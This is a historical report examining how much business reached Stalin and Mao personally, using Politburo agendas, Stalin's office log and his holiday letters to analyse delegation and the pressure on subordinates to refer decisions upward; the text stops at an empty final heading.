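# How Many Decisions Stalin and Mao Made Themselves, and Where Their Attention Ran Out

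## Personal rule, delegation and the surviving records

Joseph Stalin led the Soviet Union from the end of the 1920s until he died in March 1953. Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party from the early 1940s, and the People's Republic of China from its founding in 1949, until he died in September 1976. Each man had a party and a state to work for him but still decided a great deal himself, from the movements of armies to the distribution of tractors. Enough of the paperwork survives for historians to count part of what they did. This report is about how much one ruler can decide and what happens to the decisions he doesn't make.

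A restaurant can illustrate the terms used here. The owner's *decision load* is the number of questions that reach her each day, about matters such as wages, the menu and the broken freezer, and the time she spends answering them. She can reduce it by *delegation*, for instance by letting the cook choose the fish. If she keeps choosing the fish herself, although the cook could do it well, that is *micromanagement*. Delegation carries a risk, because the cook knows which fish is fresh, the owner doesn't, and the cook may want to favour a cousin who has a stall at the market. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting a subordinate who knows more, and wants something else, to do what the superior wants. *Distortion* is a change to information on its way up, as when the cook tells the owner that the cousin's fish was the cheapest when it wasn't.

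*Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Soviet archives, describes Stalin's rule as a *nested dictatorship*. Stalin and his closest colleagues could make only a few of the important decisions themselves, so they handed power down a hierarchy in which each official ruled those below him as Stalin ruled the whole. Despite this delegation, subordinates kept sending even trivial matters back up to Stalin, an effect that Gregory named the *dictator's curse*.

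Stalin delegated some decisions. The economic historian R. W. Davies argues in *Making Economic Policy* that Stalin lacked the time, knowledge and interest to make them all. He tracked grain collections by region, sometimes every five days, but mostly left industry to its commissar unless he thought something was going wrong. Evidence that he micromanaged one field therefore doesn't show that he micromanaged others.

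### The Soviet bodies

The Politburo was the small committee at the top of the Communist Party. In February 1932 it had ten full members and three candidates. Formally, the Central Committee, a larger body of senior party officials, elected the Politburo and could call it to account, but in practice the Politburo had authority over the Central Committee. The government had its own cabinet, Sovnarkom, the Council of People's Commissars (the Council of Ministers from 1946). It had fifteen members in 1931 and was led by Vyacheslav Molotov.

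Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, found that the Politburo almost always approved Sovnarkom's decrees in advance. It also kept control of foreign affairs, defence and security, though Sovnarkom was formally responsible for them. The Politburo could issue its decisions as Central Committee resolutions, government decrees, joint decrees of the two, or orders from a single ministry, so the name at the head of a Soviet decree is a poor guide to who made it.

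Most Politburo members also ran a branch of government or a territory, such as heavy industry, defence, the railways, Leningrad or Ukraine, so Stalin faced the principal-agent problem within the Politburo itself. Gregory and Harrison cite Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who pursued "disloyal" factory managers while he headed the party's control commission but ardently defended them once he was minister of heavy industry.

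Gregory and Harrison think Stalin kept Gosplan, the state planning commission, because he needed someone to tell him the truth. Ministers were responsible for results and so had a motive to misreport them, whereas Gosplan's leaders had only to report honestly. Gosplan had fifty specialists in 1925 and about 900 in the early 1930s. After Stalin purged it in 1929, it avoided detailed allocation as far as it could, although textbooks portrayed it as the body that ran the economy.

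Stalin became the party's General Secretary in 1922, but historians disagree about when he became dominant. Before the archives opened, they dated his dictatorship anywhere from Lenin's death in 1924 to the terror of 1936–1938. Rees holds that the Politburo remained a force from 1928 to 1932, though Stalin was already more than first among equals. Gregory and Harrison date his unchallenged rule from about 1932. Khlevniuk (2009), in *Stalin as dictator*, describes a "weak dictator" school that thought he lost real control in certain periods even after that. This view is hard to reconcile with Rees's finding of no instance in which the Politburo blocked him, although officials further down could still have ignored him.

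### The Chinese bodies

The Chinese party took over much of the Soviet design, including a Central Committee and a Politburo. In the 1940s its Secretariat was the small group of leaders, including Mao, who ran daily affairs. In 1956 a Standing Committee of the Politburo took over that role, and the Secretariat, now under Deng Xiaoping, became the office that turned the leaders' decisions into instructions. The Central Military Commission commanded the armed forces for the party, and Mao chaired it from the second half of the 1930s until his death. The State Council, the cabinet, dates from 1954. Zhou Enlai led it as premier, as he had led its predecessor since 1949.

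Mao entered the inner leadership in January 1935, during the Long March, the Communist armies' retreat across China. In March 1943 his colleagues made him chairman of the Politburo and the Secretariat and gave him the right to make the final decision on matters the Secretariat discussed. Stalin's title of General Secretary never carried that formal right. Mao had no serious rival by the party congress of 1945, which wrote his thought into the party's constitution.

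### Stalin's papers

Until the late 1980s, historians of Stalin's government worked from speeches, newspapers, published decrees and émigré accounts. Davies recalls that he and his colleagues "naïvely" assumed that the 3,990 economic and government decrees published between 1930 and 1941 were a high proportion of the total, which turned out to be 32,415.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Russian state opened most of the central party and government archives for the Stalin period. Researchers could now read the Politburo's minutes, which record attendance, agendas and decisions. They could also read Sovnarkom's decrees, verbatim reports of Central Committee sessions, Stalin's letters to his deputies, and the *office log*, a register of who entered and left his Kremlin office and when. The main party archive in Moscow received Stalin's own papers from the Presidential Archive between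 1993 and 2011, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The papers include roughly 40,000 documents, and Yale University Press chose about 28,000 of them to put online.

Stalin's circle also wrote down things that other regimes kept off paper. In his introduction to Yale University Press's *The Stalin Digital Archive*, the historian J. Arch Getty contrasts this with Hitler, who left almost nothing in writing about many of his gravest decisions. When Stalin and the Politburo decided in 1940 to shoot more than 20,000 captured Polish officers, they recorded the decision and their reasons for it.

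Important parts of the archives stayed closed. Wilson Center's *The Final Years of the USSR* lists the Presidential Archive, the former KGB central archive and the foreign intelligence archive as never having opened to scholars. Gregory and Harrison call the presidential and security archives "largely closed", which is probably more accurate, since Davies cited letters from the Presidential Archive. Some of the Stalin papers that had moved to the party archive were also still unavailable around 2020, according to an East View directory of Russian archives.

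Since then access has worsened, though the restrictions have been applied inconsistently. In March 2025 the federal archive agency, Rosarkhiv, issued an order under which archives can restrict unclassified documents whose distribution might harm Russia's interests. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *In the dark* (2025) reported that archives had begun giving the case files of Stalin's victims only to relatives, and that the presidential administration counted about 4.5 million open files containing "sensitive information". One researcher, Vladimir Redekop, sued. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation upheld the order in May 2026 in its *Апелляционное определение* (2026), or appeal ruling, but by then Rosarkhiv had decided that it had no grounds to withhold the files he wanted and had sent him copies. NeMoskva (2026) reported in January that a regional archive in Sverdlovsk had resumed giving victims'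 case files to researchers.

Foreigners also face visa and administrative hurdles. Bryson writes in *Russian History without Russia* (2025) that no law appears to bar them from the reading rooms, but that these hurdles have made access "a theoretical proposition" for scholars from Britain, the United States and the European Union. Aaron Retish, a historian at Wayne State University, says in Times Higher Education's *Locked out of archives, scholars forced to study Russia from afar* (2025) that most Western scholars have almost no access. Other scholars can still check much of the existing work on Stalin's workload, because many of the central documents are in print, online, or on microfilm at the Hoover Institution in California. The lack of access is a bigger problem for new counts from unpublished files.

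### Mao's papers

The party that Mao led still governs China and controls his papers. Most are in its Central Archives in Beijing. In *Peeping Through the Bamboo Curtain*, the historian Kazushi Minami expected even partial access to take years, if not decades. Xinhua's *China's Central Archives opens more historical documents to public* (2023) announced the release of more than 129,000 documents, which brought the total above 200,000 and included some from central bodies after 1949. The archives released another 57,000 in July 2025 to mark the anniversary of the war against Japan. According to Xinhua's *China's Central Archives opens over 57,000 documents to public* (2025), more than 40,000 of these concern that war, so they are little help in learning which matters reached Mao in 1958.

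For a few years, researchers could use the Foreign Ministry archive instead. *Navigating China's archives* (2016), published by the Asian Studies Association of Australia, reports that a researcher could print documents there in 2008, but that by 2010 staff had restricted the printing of anything signed by leaders such as Mao. In 2012, according to UnHerd, officials closed most of the collection, and the only explanation they gave was a word meaning "tidying up". VOA, the American broadcaster, cites historians who say that most local archives have also been restricted since 2010 and that digitisation has let censors black out much of what remains.

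Scholars of Mao depend mostly on what the party has chosen to publish. The central work is an official thirteen-volume edition of his manuscripts from 1949 onward, published between 1987 and 1998. It contains telegrams, letters, drafts and many *marginal instructions* (*pishi*), his handwritten comments on documents, which officials treated as orders. Party historians have also compiled almost day-by-day chronologies of his activities. Memoirs by colleagues, secretaries and his doctor fill some gaps, but faulty memory and self-interest make them less reliable.

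Outside researchers cannot compare these editions with what their editors left out. Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, uses a statistical term for such gaps, "missing not at random", because politically awkward documents are the most likely to be absent. He is writing mainly about research on China today, but the point surely applies with more force to the papers of the state's founder. The published material can show how Mao handled a particular campaign or report, but a count of his decisions made from it is a minimum, and perhaps a skewed one. Historians of the Soviet Union have long and nearly continuous series of decisions, which are much better for counting.

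### Counting decisions

Even good series can mislead, because a signature does not show that the signer considered the decision. In September 1931, Davies reports, Stalin wrote from his holiday to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich about an important reform of wages in the metal and coal industries. He had not read the resolution and wrote, "I am voting for them on trust." In a tally of Politburo votes this would look like any other decision by Stalin. *Polling* (*opros*), in which members approved a proposal one by one without meeting, made such votes easy. Sometimes Stalin decided a matter himself and then required each of his colleagues to endorse it, to make them accomplices.

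The surviving papers are also not a representative sample. *Poisoned ink* (Medvedev, 1995) reports that when a commission came to collect Stalin's personal archive from his Kremlin study, two days after his funeral, it found the big safe and the desk drawers empty. Medvedev's story that Stalin's heirs burned the contents in the study's stove is second-hand, and a biographer of Stalin blamed only the security chief, Lavrentii Beria. Stalin's letters to Molotov survive only because Molotov gave them to the party archive in 1969, and he kept back those from the Great Terror. Most of Stalin's letters to his deputies come from his holidays, when he could not talk to them in person, and from 1936 telephone calls increasingly replaced letters even then. A thinner file from the late 1930s therefore does not necessarily mean that Stalin was less busy.

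Minutes can hide disagreement. After reading many Soviet minutes, Graziosi (1999), in *The new Soviet archival sources*, looked at those of his own faculty's meetings, which he had attended. He concluded that anyone who wrote the university's history from them would "fabricate a lie", since they showed the professors almost always agreeing. The Politburo's minutes likewise contain no debates and no votes. Graziosi also warns against treating the lack of a document as proof that nothing happened, since a telephone call in the night could have settled the matter beforehand.

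Finally, the number of papers Stalin handled does not show how many hours he worked on them. In July 1935 the head of Gosplan proposed an investment plan of 19 billion roubles for the following year. Stalin proposed 22 billion, and after a week of conferences in which he played the central part, the figure stood at 27 billion, or 25 billion if building costs fell as planned. All this work produced one decree, while the wage resolution of 1931 had taken him only a line in a letter. The office log comes closer to measuring time, but it lists names and hours without the business discussed, and it covers only the Kremlin office. In his last years Stalin spent most of his time at his dacha outside Moscow.

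## How much business reached Stalin: agendas, decrees and office hours

The Politburo settled 2,866 items in 1930, when it met 38 times, and 3,301 in 1940, when it met twice. An item is an agenda entry with a recorded decision, whether or not the members met to discuss it. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, counted the items in the Politburo's published agendas and added up the hours in Stalin's office log. The table gives Wheatcroft's figures for 1930–1940 and a few later years.

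| Year | Politburo meetings | Items settled at meetings | All items | Days Stalin received visitors | Hours with visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 38 | 1,089 | 2,866 | 103 | – |
| 1931 | 57 | 1,303 | 3,878 | 167 | 407 |
| 1932 | 43 | 1,446 | 3,705 | 161 | 478 |
| 1933 | 24 | 443 | 3,245 | 164 | 589 |
| 1934 | 18 | 309 | 3,945 | 140 | 501 |
| 1935 | 15 | 105 | 3,471 | 126 | 398 |
| 1936 | 9 | 88 | 3,367 | 116 | 343 |
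| 1937 | 6 | 23 | 3,425 | 241 | 828 |
| 1938 | 4 | 19 | 2,185 | 178 | 566 |
| 1939 | 2 | 6 | 3,080 | 250 | 931 |
| 1940 | 2 | 8 | 3,301 | 214 | 740 |
| 1942 | 0 | 0 | 1,211 | 231 | 1,009 |
| 1947 | 1 | 3 | 1,044 | 136 | 342 |
| 1951 | 0 | 0 | 3,214 | 47 | 94 |
| 1952 | 0 | 0 | 1,785 | 37 | 73 |

Rees (2004), in *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship*, made his own count from the same agendas. It differs from Wheatcroft's by less than 5 per cent in most years of the 1930s and by about 10 per cent in 1938 and 1939, too little to change the pattern. Wheatcroft counts 1,858 items in 1928. The number roughly doubled by 1931, as the state took over farming and forced rapid industrialization, and from then until 1940 it fell below 3,000 only in 1938.

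The government cabinet, Sovnarkom, also issued 32,415 decrees in 1930–1941, according to Davies. More than 5,000 were top secret, and only a handful of officials could see them. By Wheatcroft's figures, the Politburo settled about 39,000 items in the same twelve years. The totals overlap because the Politburo approved many government decrees, so adding them would count some business twice. Either total alone averages between seven and nine matters for every day of the period.

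A count like this gives trivial and major decisions the same weight. Between 7 February and 20 July 1933, during the famine, the Politburo took 35 separate decisions to release small amounts of food grain to the countryside, and another 13 to release seed. In October 1934 Stalin decided to abolish bread rationing, which meant resetting prices and wages across the country. According to a chapter in Rees's volume, the Politburo agreed six days after he wrote to propose it. The abolition of rationing would appear in the count as one item at most. Rees warns that many of the decisions were routine administration, and that major changes of policy often don't show up as single decisions. The totals are much better evidence of how much paper passed through the top of the system than of how much thought went into the decisions.

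### Fewer meetings

The Politburo's meetings are harder to count than the items it settled. A published collection of its documents lists 47 sessions for 1932, but Rees found that only 30 of these were formal. The other 17 were working sessions, which the Politburo held between the formal ones to clear the backlog. In 1931 the formal sessions usually fell on the 5th, 15th and 25th of the month and the working sessions on the 10th, 20th and 30th. About 17 people came to a working session, which typically issued some twenty decisions in a batch. Stalin always attended these sessions when he was in Moscow.

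Formal Politburo sessions fell steeply, from 30 in 1932 to 18 in 1934. Comparing total meetings, 47 in 1932 and 18 in 1934, exaggerates the decline because the 1932 total includes working sessions, which the Politburo stopped holding after that year. Formal sessions kept falling after 1934, and Gregory and Harrison report only one meeting in the second half of 1937.

Formal Politburo sessions in the early 1930s were crowded, with an average of 67 people attending in 1932, only seven of them full members. Most of the others belonged to the Central Committee or the party's control commission, and could speak but not vote. Kaganovich and Molotov presided rather than Stalin, according to Michigan State University's *The Politbiuro in the 1930s*.

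Wheatcroft describes the procedure for reaching a decision. Whoever raised a question, often a ministry, had to supply a draft resolution. The party Secretariat then either put the draft on the next agenda or circulated it to the members for their votes. If it reached a session, the members could accept it, reject it, postpone it, or send it to a small commission, which might have about five days to redraft it. Members rarely drafted anything during a session. Stalin might pencil in small changes beforehand, and others might add a few during the meeting, but the commission dealt with matters of substance.

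Wheatcroft concludes that by the early 1930s the formal Politburo sessions were largely "a switching and recording mechanism". Rees gives them more weight because, up to 1932, Stalin and the other leaders put a great deal of time into them and had to explain and justify policy there to a wide circle of senior officials. Both could be right, since a meeting of 67 people can be useless for drafting and still be a place where awkward questions get asked. When the meetings stopped, the Politburo could still make decisions almost as well as before, but senior officials no longer had a regular chance to hear the reasons for them.

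### One day's agenda

Gregory and Harrison report that the session of 5 March 1932, which they call representative, had 171 points on its agenda and 69 participants. If it lasted ten hours without breaks, which is a generous guess, each point would have had about three and a half minutes on average. In a five-hour session, each would have had less than two.

The attendance was certainly typical, but the agenda probably wasn't. Wheatcroft's totals for 1932 work out at about 34 items settled at each meeting, or about 82 for each set of minutes if we include decisions that members had approved since the last meeting. So either 5 March was an exceptionally heavy day, or the 171 points included many that the session merely noted. If only 34 needed discussion, a ten-hour session could have given each nearly eighteen minutes. Three and a half minutes is therefore better read as a lower bound on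 the time for a contested item than as an estimate.

### Polling and commissions

The Politburo switched to polling its members, so it could keep making decisions without meeting. Wheatcroft counts 809 items settled this way in 1930, 2,110 in 1932 and 3,527 in 1934, almost ten a day. Rees calculates that formal sessions approved 39 per cent of all Politburo decisions in 1932, 13 per cent in 1933 and 0.6 per cent in 1937.

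In principle, a member who received a proposal could object and have the Politburo discuss it. Rees does not know whether members ever used this right, and he suspects that polling was mostly "pseudo-consultation". The number of proposals supports his suspicion. Most members ran a ministry or a territory, and ten proposals a day would have left them little time to study those outside their own field or discuss them with one another.

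Even this form of consultation had disappeared by 1940 in both historians' counts, though they date its end differently. Wheatcroft counts 3,186 polled items in 1937 and 1,851 in 1938, while Rees counts only 1,314 and 278. Their overall yearly totals are close, so they seem to disagree about how to classify entries in the agendas. By 1940 a small inner group was taking the decisions and recording them as "decisions of the Politburo", of which there were more than 3,000 that year.

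Commissions did much of the preparation. Some were permanent, such as those for defence, foreign currency and, from August 1933, transport. The Politburo set up others to draft particular decrees. Kaganovich, who managed the Politburo's business for Stalin, relied heavily on commissions and sat on many. In 1937 the Politburo created two commissions with power to decide foreign and domestic policy. After the war Stalin continued to work through small groups he picked. The one he set up for foreign affairs in August 1945 had five members, including himself. By October 1946 it had seven members and was also responsible for domestic policy. It had grown to nine by September 1947 and shrank to five again in 1949.

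Both the workload and Stalin's appetite for power seem to have contributed to the decline in meetings. Business had doubled by 1931, two years before the sharpest fall in meetings, and the leaders were already looking for ways to cope, such as limiting the agenda and the time for presenting each item. Molotov later defended the change by saying that it settled problems quickly. But Stalin could have saved time without shutting out most of the people who used to attend. Meeting in his office let him choose both the subjects and the people present. Even Wheatcroft, who sees Stalin as more collegial than most historians do, thinks he wanted "more controlled participation".

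Stalin tried to delegate some of this work. In 1922 he attended 94 meetings of the Secretariat and the Orgburo, the party body that dealt with appointments and organisation. He attended 13 in 1928 and one in 1929, leaving these bodies to his deputies, first Molotov and then Kaganovich. In April 1931, on his proposal, the Secretariat and Molotov received authority to settle routine requests from the provinces and send the Politburo only those of special importance. But other business replaced any requests this kept from the Politburo, whose total dipped only slightly in 1932 and 1933 and reached its peak for the decade in 1934.

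The central staff was small for this volume of business. Gregory and Harrison put the Politburo's staff at 230 specialists in the early 1930s, about a quarter of the number at Gosplan, the planning commission. Drafts therefore came mainly from the ministries, which wanted money and materials and knew more than anyone who might check their claims. Central Committee departments also investigated the ministries and prepared papers for the Politburo. The departments' influence is hard to judge because their files did not survive 1941.

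The Politburo's agendas are a poor guide to Stalin's workload during the war, because a new State Defence Committee, which he headed, took over the main decisions in 1941. Rees counts only 903 Politburo decisions for 1944, against 3,515 for 1940. The numbers stayed near 1,000 a year until 1948, then jumped to 2,430 in 1949 and 3,265 in 1951. Rees reads the jump as an effort to restore the party's authority over the government. If so, part of the increase may be business that the government had previously settled in its own name.

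Stalin tried once to bring back regular meetings. In December 1945 the Politburo resolved, on his proposal, to meet every Tuesday. Rees lists seven formal sessions for 1946, one for 1947 and one for 1949.

### The office log

Wheatcroft and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne put the office log into a database. It has about 30,000 entries for 1930–1953, covering some 2,800 visitors. Stalin spent about 10,700 hours with them, on 3,437 of the period's 8,462 days. He was on holiday for an average of 63 days a year, and when in Moscow he received visitors on roughly half of his working days.

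Stalin did not take his usual long summer holiday from 1937 to 1944, and his busiest years fell in this period. He received visitors on 250 days in 1939 and for 1,009 hours in 1942. On days with visitors, he spent about 3.6 hours with them in 1934 and 4.4 hours in 1942. In the years when he was away longest, he also tended to receive visitors on a smaller share of his days in Moscow, so he did not make up for long holidays by seeing more people when he returned.

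Molotov was present for 77 per cent of all the hours in the register. Georgii Malenkov, a party secretary who rose during the war, came next, with 33 per cent. Molotov attended only 4 of the 88 meetings in Stalin's office from January to November 1930, but 11 of 15 in December, the month he became head of the government. From then on, Stalin supervised the government largely by talking to Molotov.

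The log doesn't list the topics of meetings, so the visitors' jobs are the only clue to what they discussed. The jobs show that Stalin's attention shifted. Military men made up 7.5 per cent of the attendance in 1934, 41 per cent in 1944 and 6 per cent in 1947. The share of government ministers and their deputies fell from 46 per cent in 1939 to 27 per cent in 1943, and rose again after the war. In 1937, as the terror grew, the security chief Nikolai Yezhov was in the room for 544 of the 828 hours logged. Stalin could lengthen his day somewhat, but giving more of it to one field still left a smaller share for the others.

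Wheatcroft thinks the amount of group discussion shows that Stalin was not a lone dictator who made every decision himself, and he calls the system up to the end of the war "Team-Stalin". He cites Boris Bazhanov, a former secretary of Stalin's who defected in 1928. Bazhanov recalled that Stalin let everyone else speak first and then proposed the conclusion that most of them were already moving towards. Wheatcroft adds that Stalin's surviving colleagues had good reason after 1953 to say that he had shut them out, since it reduced their share of the blame.

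This is a fair warning about the memoirs, but the log isn't enough to prove the whole argument. Bazhanov was describing the 1920s, when Stalin still had rivals. The log lists only names and times, so it doesn't show whether the people in the room were arguing with Stalin or taking orders from him. Rees interprets the same meetings as the center of a personal dictatorship, in which Stalin chose the subjects and could summon any official to account for his work. He also concedes that historians know little about how the meetings ran, or whether anyone prepared papers for them. The log does show that Stalin spent a large part of his working life listening to, questioning or instructing other people, and that at least one close colleague was present most of the time.

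### The 1,700 hours

Gregory and Harrison, citing a 1996 book by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, write that Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934, or more than 200 eight-hour days. They describe 1934 as a typical year. Their figure is hard to reconcile with the log, for which Wheatcroft gives a 1934 total of 501 hours.

Stalin received visitors on 140 days in 1934, so he would have had to sit with them for about twelve hours on each of those days to reach 1,700 hours. No year in Wheatcroft's figures comes near that total, not even 1942. Meetings outside the office cannot account for the missing 1,200 hours either. Stalin attended 14 Politburo meetings in 1934, and each would have had to last about 86 hours. The party congress early that year and a few committees would add some time, but not nearly enough.

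The most likely explanation for the disputed figure is that somebody added up each visitor's hours separately, so that one hour Stalin spent with five people counted as five. Wheatcroft gives the share of the 501 hours in 1934 for which each of the eight most frequent visitors was present. The shares range from 68 per cent for Molotov to 16 per cent for Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state, and add up to 344 per cent. For 501 hours, that is about 1,720 hours, almost exactly the disputed figure.

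The match may be this close partly by luck, since it depends on stopping at eight people. But Wheatcroft notes that Khlevniuk's book has an appendix listing the number and length of visits to Stalin from 1931 to 1939, which is the kind of table that would produce such a total. Molotov's hours also support this explanation. He was the most frequent visitor in 1934 and was present for about 340 hours. If Stalin had spent 1,700 hours in these meetings, Molotov would have missed four-fifths of them.

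The better figure for the time Stalin spent with visitors in his Kremlin office in 1934 is therefore about 500 hours, or less than two hours a day over the 271 days when he wasn't on holiday. Meetings in the office alone did not fill his time, so the case that he was overloaded has to rest on the paperwork, which he complained about in his letters.

### What the log leaves out

Five hundred hours understates how long Stalin worked, because the register omits his reading, his telephone calls and his conversations at the dacha and over dinner. It also omits the two or three months a year that he usually spent in the south, where he kept governing by letter and telegram and received colleagues. Wheatcroft knows of no detailed list of those visitors, though Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, came often in the early 1930s. Rees says historians know more about how the government worked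 in 1930–1936 when Stalin was away than when he was in Moscow, because in Moscow he could talk to people instead of writing to them.

Reading is probably the largest of these gaps. If Stalin had spent five minutes on each of the 3,945 items that the Politburo settled in 1934, he would have needed about 330 hours, or a little over an hour each working day. One man could do that, but five minutes was not enough to check the facts in a draft that a ministry had written in its own interest. He also received security police reports, letters and a constant stream of telegrams. He could have handled this number of decisions by signing most of them on trust, but the more of them he wanted to understand, the less manageable the work became.

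### The last years

Stalin's office hours fell sharply after the war, from 342 hours with visitors in 1947 to 227 in 1949, 94 in 1951 and 73 in 1952. In 1951 he was on holiday for 154 days and received visitors on only 47 of the remaining 211. By then nearly every meeting brought together the same small group. Six men, among them Malenkov, Beria and Nikita Khrushchev, were each present for more than 70 per cent of the hours in 1951, whereas in 1931 only Molotov had been present for more than half.

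Wheatcroft sees this as the decline of an ageing man who relied increasingly on Malenkov, Beria and the defence chief Nikolai Bulganin, and resented it. The log may overstate the change, because by then Stalin did so much of his business at the dacha. But the Politburo's agendas suggest that the decline was real. Stalin's office time came to about seven and a half minutes for each item the Politburo settled in 1934, and less than two in 1951, when the number of items was back above 3,000. To give each item as much time in 1951 as in 1934, he would have needed about 300 hours of meetings at the dacha on top of his office time.

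More likely, other people were deciding most of them. Stalin was still chairman of the Council of Ministers, but he attended its meetings less and less. In February 1947 the Council set up eight bureaux for different branches of the economy and welfare, seven of them under Politburo members, and these met every week. Rees finds that this made economic decisions more predictable and less subject to outside interference. Stalin could still step in whenever he liked, and he kept close control of foreign and defence policy, internal security, senior appointments and ideology.

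## Stalin's letters from holiday and the pressure to refer everything upward

When Stalin was on holiday, his deputies had to write to him, so for part of each year historians have a record of what the deputies thought they couldn't settle without him. From 1931 to 1936, letters and telegrams went back and forth almost daily between Moscow and the Black Sea coast. According to Rees, Stalin and his deputies also used special couriers and, from 1935, the telephone.

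Most of the surviving letters went to Molotov and Kaganovich. *Stalin's letters to Molotov, 1925-1936* covers the fight against Trotsky, the Chinese revolution and the collectivization of farming, and includes orders to execute scapegoats for economic failures. From 1931 to 1936, Kaganovich ran the Politburo when Stalin was away, and *The Stalin-Kaganovich correspondence* (Davies, 2003) contains 177 documents from these years in English.

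The Russian edition is fuller. Davies, Melanie Ilič and Oleg Khlevniuk used it for a chapter in Rees's volume, in which they counted 654 matters raised in the 349 letters and telegrams that Stalin sent to Kaganovich and other colleagues during six holidays.

| Subject | Matters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 123 | 18.8% |
| Agriculture | 105 | 16.1% |
| Internal politics, mainly appointments and reorganisations | 103 | 15.7% |
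| Foreign trade | 56 | 8.6% |
| Press and other media | 49 | 7.5% |
| Other domestic matters | 45 | 6.9% |
| Security | 43 | 6.6% |
| Industry | 37 | 5.7% |
| Transport | 27 | 4.1% |
| Military | 21 | 3.2% |
| Internal trade | 16 | 2.4% |
| Finance, foreign technology, labour and planning | 29 | 4.4% |

Few historians had expected foreign policy to be at the top. In 1983 Jonathan Haslam, a specialist on Soviet diplomacy, concluded from the documents then available that Stalin was rarely directly involved in running foreign policy day to day.

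The count has a seasonal bias. In five of the six years the letters run from August into October or November, when the state was collecting grain from the harvest, and in 1932 they run from June to August. Agriculture would probably make up a smaller share of a whole year's letters.

Stalin followed grain collection closely even on holiday. His office kept lists of the papers it sent him, and from these Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk found that he received reports on grain collection twelve times during his 1932 holiday and thirteen times during his 1935 holiday, often three or four reports at a time. In 1933, fifteen of the seventeen telegrams in the top-secret series were about grain collection, and one of the other two reported that a telegram of greetings had arrived. But he received no statistics on the size of the harvest, even in the bad year of 1936, so he knew much less about how much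 grain there was than about how much the state was collecting. He received the monthly figures for industrial output only twice in 1935 and not at all in 1936.

### Great and small matters

Some of the letters led to executions. In August 1930 Stalin told Molotov that "two or three dozen wreckers" in the State Bank and the finance commissariat must be executed, including a dozen bookkeepers. While on holiday in the summer of 1932, he initiated the law that punished the theft of collective farm property with death or at least ten years in prison. In his correspondence with Kaganovich he also dealt with architectural designs, anniversary celebrations and fares on Moscow's new metro.

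The Politburo also handled both large and small matters. According to Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders*, it approved the national economic plans and decided which factory would get three cars and who could travel abroad. Its members discussed at length whether a Soviet car should follow a Buick or a Ford design.

The attention Stalin gave a matter was a poor guide to its importance. On the night of 30–31 August 1935 a coal miner, Aleksei Stakhanov, set a record that industrial leaders turned into a national campaign to raise output. Stalin was on holiday until the end of October. His correspondence with Kaganovich mentions the campaign only in one paragraph of a telegram from Kaganovich, and Stalin apparently didn't reply to it. The minister who had done most to start the campaign was Ordzhonikidze, and Stalin did send a telegram insisting that he take a longer holiday than he wanted, for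 his health. Ordzhonikidze may have told Stalin about the campaign by telephone, though Davies, Ilič and Khlevniuk found no trace of such a call.

Stalin could also turn a minor incident into a major case. In August 1934 an officer named Nakhaev led some unarmed trainees into a Moscow barracks, called for a new revolution and ordered them to seize the weapons in the guardhouse. None of them obeyed. Kaganovich's first report was restrained, and he passed on the defence commissar's opinion that the man was a "psychopath". Stalin replied that Nakhaev must be made to confess that he belonged to an organisation and spied for a foreign power. The security police then fabricated a link to a former tsarist general and, through him, to the Estonian diplomatic mission. In December the Politburo sent the case to a secret military court. A deputy who had seen Stalin overrule Kaganovich's sensible judgement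 would be less likely to treat the next such incident as minor.

### The dictator's curse

On 12 September 1933 Stalin wrote to Molotov, agreeing that the plan for 1934 should limit investment to 21 billion roubles and growth in industrial output to 15 per cent. The next day he lost his temper over some drafts on educational establishments, which he refused to read. He wrote that the paperwork his colleagues were throwing at him was "piling up to my chest", and ordered them to "Decide yourself and decide soon!" Gregory and Harrison report that a few weeks later he berated the Politburo for not distributing tractors exactly as he had proposed.

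His colleagues therefore had good reason to ignore the order to decide for themselves. Gregory's "dictator's curse" explains why, as one deputy's position illustrates.

Suppose Kaganovich has to choose which of two regions gets a consignment of tractors. If he chooses and the harvest in the other region fails, he is responsible. If he asks Stalin first, he loses a few days and perhaps annoys him, but Stalin makes the choice. Kaganovich would gain little from choosing well himself, because nobody rewards an official for settling a dispute that never reached Stalin. So he asks, even when he is fairly sure of the answer. In August 1931 he did seek Stalin's approval in this way, when he arranged to transfer tractors from agriculture to the timber industry.

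A deputy who decides for himself also risks having the decision reversed. On 17 June 1932 the Politburo raised the investment plan for July–September by 250 million roubles. Stalin objected from the south that heavy industry was "drowning in money", and on 24 June he sent his colleagues a special letter about the danger. On 29 June he agreed to leave the plan alone, since they had already approved it. In July the finance commissar proposed a cut of 1.5 billion, and Molotov and Kaganovich favoured a smaller one. They wrote to Stalin, and after his reply of 20 July they cut 700 million over Ordzhonikidze's protests, three weeks into the quarter. After an episode like this, a deputy would rather consult Stalin first than be overruled, and a minister who had lost an argument in Moscow would know that he could still win it by appealing to Stalin on holiday.

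In a nested dictatorship, a factory manager has the same reasons to consult his ministry as the minister has to consult the Politburo. Gregory's *The Political Economy of Stalinism* describes a system run by thousands of "Stalins". Each of them received questions from below and referred the ones he didn't want to take responsibility for to his superiors.

Stalin therefore received questions in bulk, with serious and trivial ones in the same post. The officials best able to tell them apart gained nothing by holding back the trivial ones. In September 1936, for example, Kaganovich sent him the whole plan for the last quarter of the year, from industrial output and rail freight to the supply of vodka, and asked for his opinion. Stalin could not read everything, so he had to sign much of it unread or pick out a few papers that caught his eye.

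Ordering subordinates to decide more doesn't solve this, because the ruler can't bind himself to accept their decisions. Stalin could tell his colleagues to settle the drafts on education, but he could not promise that he wouldn't overrule or punish them if he disliked the result. In 1933, the year of his outburst, he showed his deputies this danger at least twice. In one case, the Politburo rebuked the state procurator, Andrei Vyshinskii, for prosecuting officials whose factories had turned out incomplete combine harvesters. Stalin condemned Ordzhonikidze and Kaganovich for supporting the rebuke, and the Politburo withdrew the resolution.

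### The rubber stamp

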